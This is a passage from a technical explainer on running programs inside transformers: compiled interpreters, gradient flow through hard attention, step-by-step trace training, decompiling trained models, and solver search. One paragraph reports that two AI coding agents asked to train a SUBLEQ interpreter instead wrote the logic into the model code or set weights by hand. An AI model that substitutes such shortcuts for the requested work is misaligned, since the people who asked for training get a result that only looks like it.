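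ALTA's SUBLEQ interpreter uses three layers per instruction, compared with nine in the earlier construction, but its number of hidden units grows with the cube of the number of values a memory cell can hold. For 8-bit cells, that is on the order of 17 million units. In the earlier construction, the number of hidden units grows only with the logarithm of that number of values.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into eight layers and adds a compiler for a subset of C. The program is part of the model's input, so the same 4.7 million parameters can run any program that fits into 928 instruction slots, of which a Sudoku solver takes 284. Loom's attention uses a softmax, which leaves small errors, so the last layer rounds every stored bit back to exactly −1 or 1 after each instruction. This prevents the error build-up that Rafiuddin and Khan's bound allows for.

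The best-known machine of this kind comes from the company Percepta, whose *Field Notes* (2026) describe a transformer that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the transformer's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C can compile to. Unlike Loom, which overwrites its memory, Percepta's model writes every step as new tokens and works out the current state from earlier ones.

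Each lookup uses an attention head with two-dimensional keys. If address j has the key (2j, −j²) and a request for address i has the query (i, 1), the score is

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i - j)^2$$

which is highest when j = i. The head uses hard attention, so it reads only the value with the highest score. In two dimensions, the winning key always lies on the convex hull, the outline of the set of keys. Searching the hull takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of keys, which is roughly 20 comparisons for a million keys. The model has only seven layers and a width of 36, and it generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Percepta also publishes code that compiles programs directly into transformer weights.

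Other projects put compiled parts inside existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two examples, a processor compiled into the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and a file system. LM2 compiles a small trained network into layers added to a host language model. The small network trains under the host's numerical constraints so that the host can reproduce its calculations exactly.

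If the compiler and the program are correct, the transformer is also correct, up to numerical precision. But an ordinary computer runs the same C program much faster, so a transformer version is worth having only if being part of a neural network brings some advantage. The most ambitious suggestion is that training could improve the program.

### Whether gradients pass through a compiled computer

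Readers in the Hacker News thread *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (2026) quoted Percepta's post as saying that "the whole process remains differentiable". The sentence is missing from a copy of the post saved nine days later, so Percepta may have removed it.

The running example shows how far the claim holds. Addresses 0, 1 and 2 contain the values 3, 7 and 1. The right answer is 7, but the program reads address 0. For a query (i, 1), the three scores are 0, 2i − 1 and 4i − 4. At i = 0 the first score is highest, so the head reads the 3 and the loss is 16. Raising i to 0.4 changes neither the value read nor the loss. Just above 0.5, the head reads the 7 and the loss falls to 0.

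As with any hard selection, a gradient reaches the value the head read but not the address it read from, so gradient descent would change the 3 to a 7 and leave the wrong address in place. The model also writes its trace by picking one token at a time, and no gradient passes through those choices either.

A softmax restores the missing gradient, but its output is no longer exact. At a temperature of 1, the derivative with respect to i is −8.4, which pushes the address in the right direction, but the head outputs a blend, 4.0, instead of 3. At 0.05, the output is within 10⁻⁸ of 3, but the derivative shrinks to about −3 × 10⁻⁶. Loom's softmax is just as sharp. When Loom fetches an instruction, any other instruction whose address differs by a single bit gets a weight of about 10⁻⁹, so the gradient carries almost no information about whether that other instruction would have been better.

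A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that a straight-through estimator would supply a gradient, but that the convex-hull shortcut wouldn't speed up the backward pass in the same way. Tzamos suggests a softmax over only the k highest-scoring keys, which keeps the search fast. The gradient would then reflect comparisons among only those k keys, which is also the weakness of ordinary top-k selection.

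A compiled computer is therefore more useful as a fixed part of a larger model than as a starting point for further training. Gradients can still train a component that supplies the numbers the computer works on, as long as the addresses are right.

### Supervising every step

A trace is a record of the correct intermediate results for one input, usually from running a known algorithm. It helps because, once the right option at a step is known, selecting it is an ordinary classification problem. If c is the correct option, the usual loss is −log p_c, and its gradient is

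$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \frac{p_j - \delta_{jc}}{\tau}$$

where δ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With the running example's logits of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, and the second option correct, the gradient at τ = 1 is (0.52, −0.61, 0.09). At τ = 0.01 it is (100, −100, 0), whereas the squared error of the output gave the second logit a gradient of only −3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The classification gradient stays large for as long as the choice is confidently wrong, so there is no need to anneal.

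The values 3, 7 and 1 don't appear in this gradient, so training can't settle on a blend that happens to produce the right number. The model can also learn a step before it has learned the later ones. In the pattern-completion program, a trace would show that the first head should output the previous token, and the head could learn this before the second head learned to use it. The trace would not show which gates and predicate rows produce that output. Training would still have to find those, but with a loss computed directly on the head's output.

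Shaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on parity. They trained on strings of up to 20 digits and tested on strings of up to 40. The traces came from three ALTA programs. Two update the parity one position at a time; one finds the neighbouring position by its distance, and the other by its absolute number. The third counts all the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the count is odd.

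| Training | Up to 20 digits (%) | More than 20 digits (%) | More than 20 ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, step by step, relative positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traces, step by step, absolute positions | 100 | 52 | 51 |
| Traces, counting | 100 | 78 | 50 |
| End to end, eight configurations | 100 | 49–65 | 48–52 |

Guessing would score about 50%. Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention heads of the trace-trained models and trained only the MLP, which gave these models another advantage besides the traces. The table therefore doesn't show that traces alone would have been enough.

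The three results show that the choice of algorithm matters as much as the supervision. The counting program needs a separate rule for each number of 1s, and no training string contains more than 20. The program with absolute positions needs embeddings for positions that never occur in training. The program with relative positions has only seven rules, and short strings use all of them. Shaw and colleagues could predict all three results by deleting the rules and embeddings that the training data never used and running what was left. This test requires no training and would also catch a gap like the missing answer column for seven in Lee and colleagues' histogram program.

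Models trained end to end behaved like the counting program, even though a pared-down version of that program has 31 rules instead of seven. Shaw and colleagues note that counting needs the fewest layers. On SCAN, models trained end to end generalised poorly even with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, so extra depth alone did not produce a step-by-step solution.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) also combined traces with discrete states in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. They trained networks to imitate classic graph algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using intermediate steps from a benchmark, known in that field as hints. After every step, the network must assign each node and edge one of a fixed set of states, and hard attention lets each node receive a message from only one neighbour per head.

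Distances can't be reduced to a few states, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova keep them in a separate channel. The states determine whether the network keeps a number, adds 1 to it or passes it to a neighbour, and the numbers affect only which neighbour attention selects. The network doesn't have to learn addition, because adding an edge's length to a distance is a built-in operation.

They trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and report perfect scores on test graphs of up to 1,600. They could also prove that the learned algorithms are correct on any input, because the design leaves only finitely many state transitions to check. Training still relaxes the choice of states with annealed Gumbel-Softmax, and the hints provide a correct target for that choice at every step.

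### Training a one-instruction computer

Step-by-step training especially suits a SUBLEQ interpreter. Running one instruction on a random memory state gives a training example, so the supply is unlimited. *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the hand-built version, describes an attempt to train an ordinary transformer as such an interpreter.

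In 2026, Papailiopoulos gave the problem to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. One of his students had tried it a few years earlier and given up after a couple of weeks. The agents' first attempts at training failed too. Codex then wrote parts of the SUBLEQ logic into the model's code, and Claude Code set the weights by hand.

Two changes helped Claude Code succeed in a second round, with guidance from Papailiopoulos. One was to represent numbers as single bytes, which reduced the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 256. The other was to weight the loss 100 times as heavily at the positions an instruction changes, which removed the incentive to copy the input. Each instruction changes only two of the 33 numbers in the machine's state, so a model that copies its input gets 94% of them right without learning what the instruction does.

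The final model has 4.9 million parameters and simulates a machine with 32 memory cells of 8 bits each. It made no errors on about 3,700 single steps that it hadn't seen in training. Papailiopoulos also ran it in a loop on about 800 instances of programs such as multiplication, division and square root, and more than 99.5% of the results were correct. The longest correct calculation took 61 steps. Training included single steps from multiplication, but no complete run of any of these programs.

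The test on whole programs is more informative because errors accumulate. Even with no errors in 3,700 steps, the true error rate could be as high as 0.08% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would introduce errors into about 5% of 61-step calculations. Almost all the errors that did occur were in copying unchanged cells, not in the subtraction or the jump. Larger numbers may be much harder. Codex worked with 24-bit values and never reached the 99% accuracy target, mainly because it got large results wrong.

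The trained version of an informal rebuild of Percepta's design also struggled with arithmetic. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a blog post on austegard.com written largely by an AI model, reports that compiled weights ran every test program exactly, but the trained version got at most 39 of 50 traces entirely right because it couldn't learn to add reliably.

Papailiopoulos's model learned to execute programs but not to find them, so someone still has to write the SUBLEQ code. The interpreter is an ordinary transformer with no readable version. For a person who wants a readable program, training an interpreter is a less reliable substitute for compiling one.

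### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues train the transformer as usual and extract a program from it afterwards. Their method, which applies to small GPT-2-style transformers, first rewrites the network exactly as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that keeps softmax attention. The rewrite follows every path that information can take through the network, so each variable holds something recognisable, such as a distribution over tokens or positions, instead of a mixture in the residual stream.

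The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact program would have 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues remove every part whose removal barely changes the model's predictions, and replace learned matrices with standard ones, such as "key equals query", where this does no harm. This leaves a three-line program that averages the one-hot vectors of all the tokens and picks the largest entry.

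Another model learned to copy strings in which no token occurs twice. Its program uses the same two steps as the pattern-completion program, but the model learned them without gates, predicate matrices or a temperature.

Huang and colleagues trained on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested on strings of up to 150. They counted decompiling as a success if the program gave the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs:

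| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method worked for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a model generalised and for none of the other six. This fits an older conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. A model that learned a separate trick for each length has no short program to recover. In a June 2026 summary, one of the researchers describes the generalising models as more interpretable, even though all the models are similar in size.

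The pattern also suggests a quick test to run before trying to decompile a model, which is to check its accuracy on inputs longer than those in training. Failing this test is a strong sign that decompiling will fail too, but passing does not guarantee success. A short program may still exist for some of the five languages where decompiling failed, since the method can fail for other reasons. For example, it has to replace each normalisation step in the network with a linear one, which does not work for every network.

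Agreement on 90% of inputs is also a loose standard for a program. A compiled program is exact, and Lee and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as a failure. A decompiled program can contain learned matrices and functions that a person has to interpret from heat maps. Such a program explains the network well, but anyone who wants to run it instead of the network should test it again.

### Searching without gradients

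The TerpreT study of 2016 was the first systematic comparison of gradient descent and conventional search on the same program-learning problems. The researchers could describe a problem once in the TerpreT language and pass it to four methods: gradient descent, a linear-programming relaxation, a general constraint solver and Sketch, a program-synthesis system that also relies on constraint solving. The constraint solver and Sketch clearly outperformed gradient descent and the linear-programming relaxation.

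The ring of binary variables from that study shows why. The first variable is 0 and neighbours must be equal, so a solver deduces that the second variable is 0, then the third, and so on. It completes a ring of 128 variables in 127 such steps and never considers a value of 0.5. Gradient descent starts from a guess about every variable at once, and it did not solve any ring of that size.

Small problems can be solved without a solver by trying every program. In the two-step example, the program reads 3, 7 or 1 and either keeps that number or adds 5. The six possible programs output 3, 7, 1, 8, 12 and 6, so checking them all quickly finds the right one, whereas the soft version ended at a blend that rounded to 3.

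The pattern-completion program has 2 × 10²² possible settings, too many to try one by one. A solver can rule out whole groups of settings after one contradiction, but its running time is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues' solver was already slow at checking finished programs, and finding a program is usually harder than checking one. Solvers also handle real-valued weights poorly, and if the program must fit every example exactly, a single mislabelled example can leave no solution.

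The TerpreT result is now ten years old, and it involved neither transformers nor current relaxations. Later work has mostly combined learning with search. The DeepCoder system trained a network to predict which operations a program would need, then used a conventional search that tried the most likely ones first. The Neural Language Interpreter instead uses gradients for the search itself.

Language models have since made it practical to propose whole programs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used one to describe attention heads in three existing language models. They gave it a summary of where a head attends and asked for Python programs that would reproduce the pattern from the text alone, then ranked the programs by how well they predicted the head's behaviour on new sentences. The programs can contain any hard choice because no gradient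 passes through them.

Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of all three models. The median overlap between predicted and actual attention was at most 70%, and replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by an average of at least 16%. These approximations are useful for a language model but far too inaccurate for an algorithm in which every selection has to be right.

For a textbook task such as sorting or reversal, a current language model can write the program. One can then test it like any other code and, if it has to run inside a transformer, compile it. Learning a program by gradient descent makes more sense when nobody can describe the rule in words, or when the program has to work with parts that only training can produce.

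### Choosing by what is known in advance

| Known in advance | Approach | What it avoids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | Compile it | All training | Many layers or hidden units, and little prospect of improving the program by gradient descent |
| The correct intermediate results | Train on every step | Vanishing gradients and misleading blends at the recorded steps | Producing the traces. Rules that the data never use stay unlearned |
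| Inputs and outputs, including some long inputs for testing | Train an ordinary transformer and decompile it | Architectural constraints and annealing | It may fail, and the program only approximates the network |
| Inputs and outputs, with a small and fully discrete space of programs | Search with a solver | Local optima | Running time that can grow exponentially, and little tolerance for errors in the data |
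| Inputs and outputs, with a large space of programs or some continuous parts | Relax the choices and anneal | Trying programs one at a time | Local optima, the soft-hard gap and many training runs |

Often only part of the program is known, and then it makes sense to fix that part and learn the rest. Shaw and colleagues, for example, compiled the attention heads and trained only the MLP. In a Transformer Program, the gates are the best part to fix first, because a gate has only a few options and training could not recover the gates in Friedman and colleagues' string-reversal experiment.
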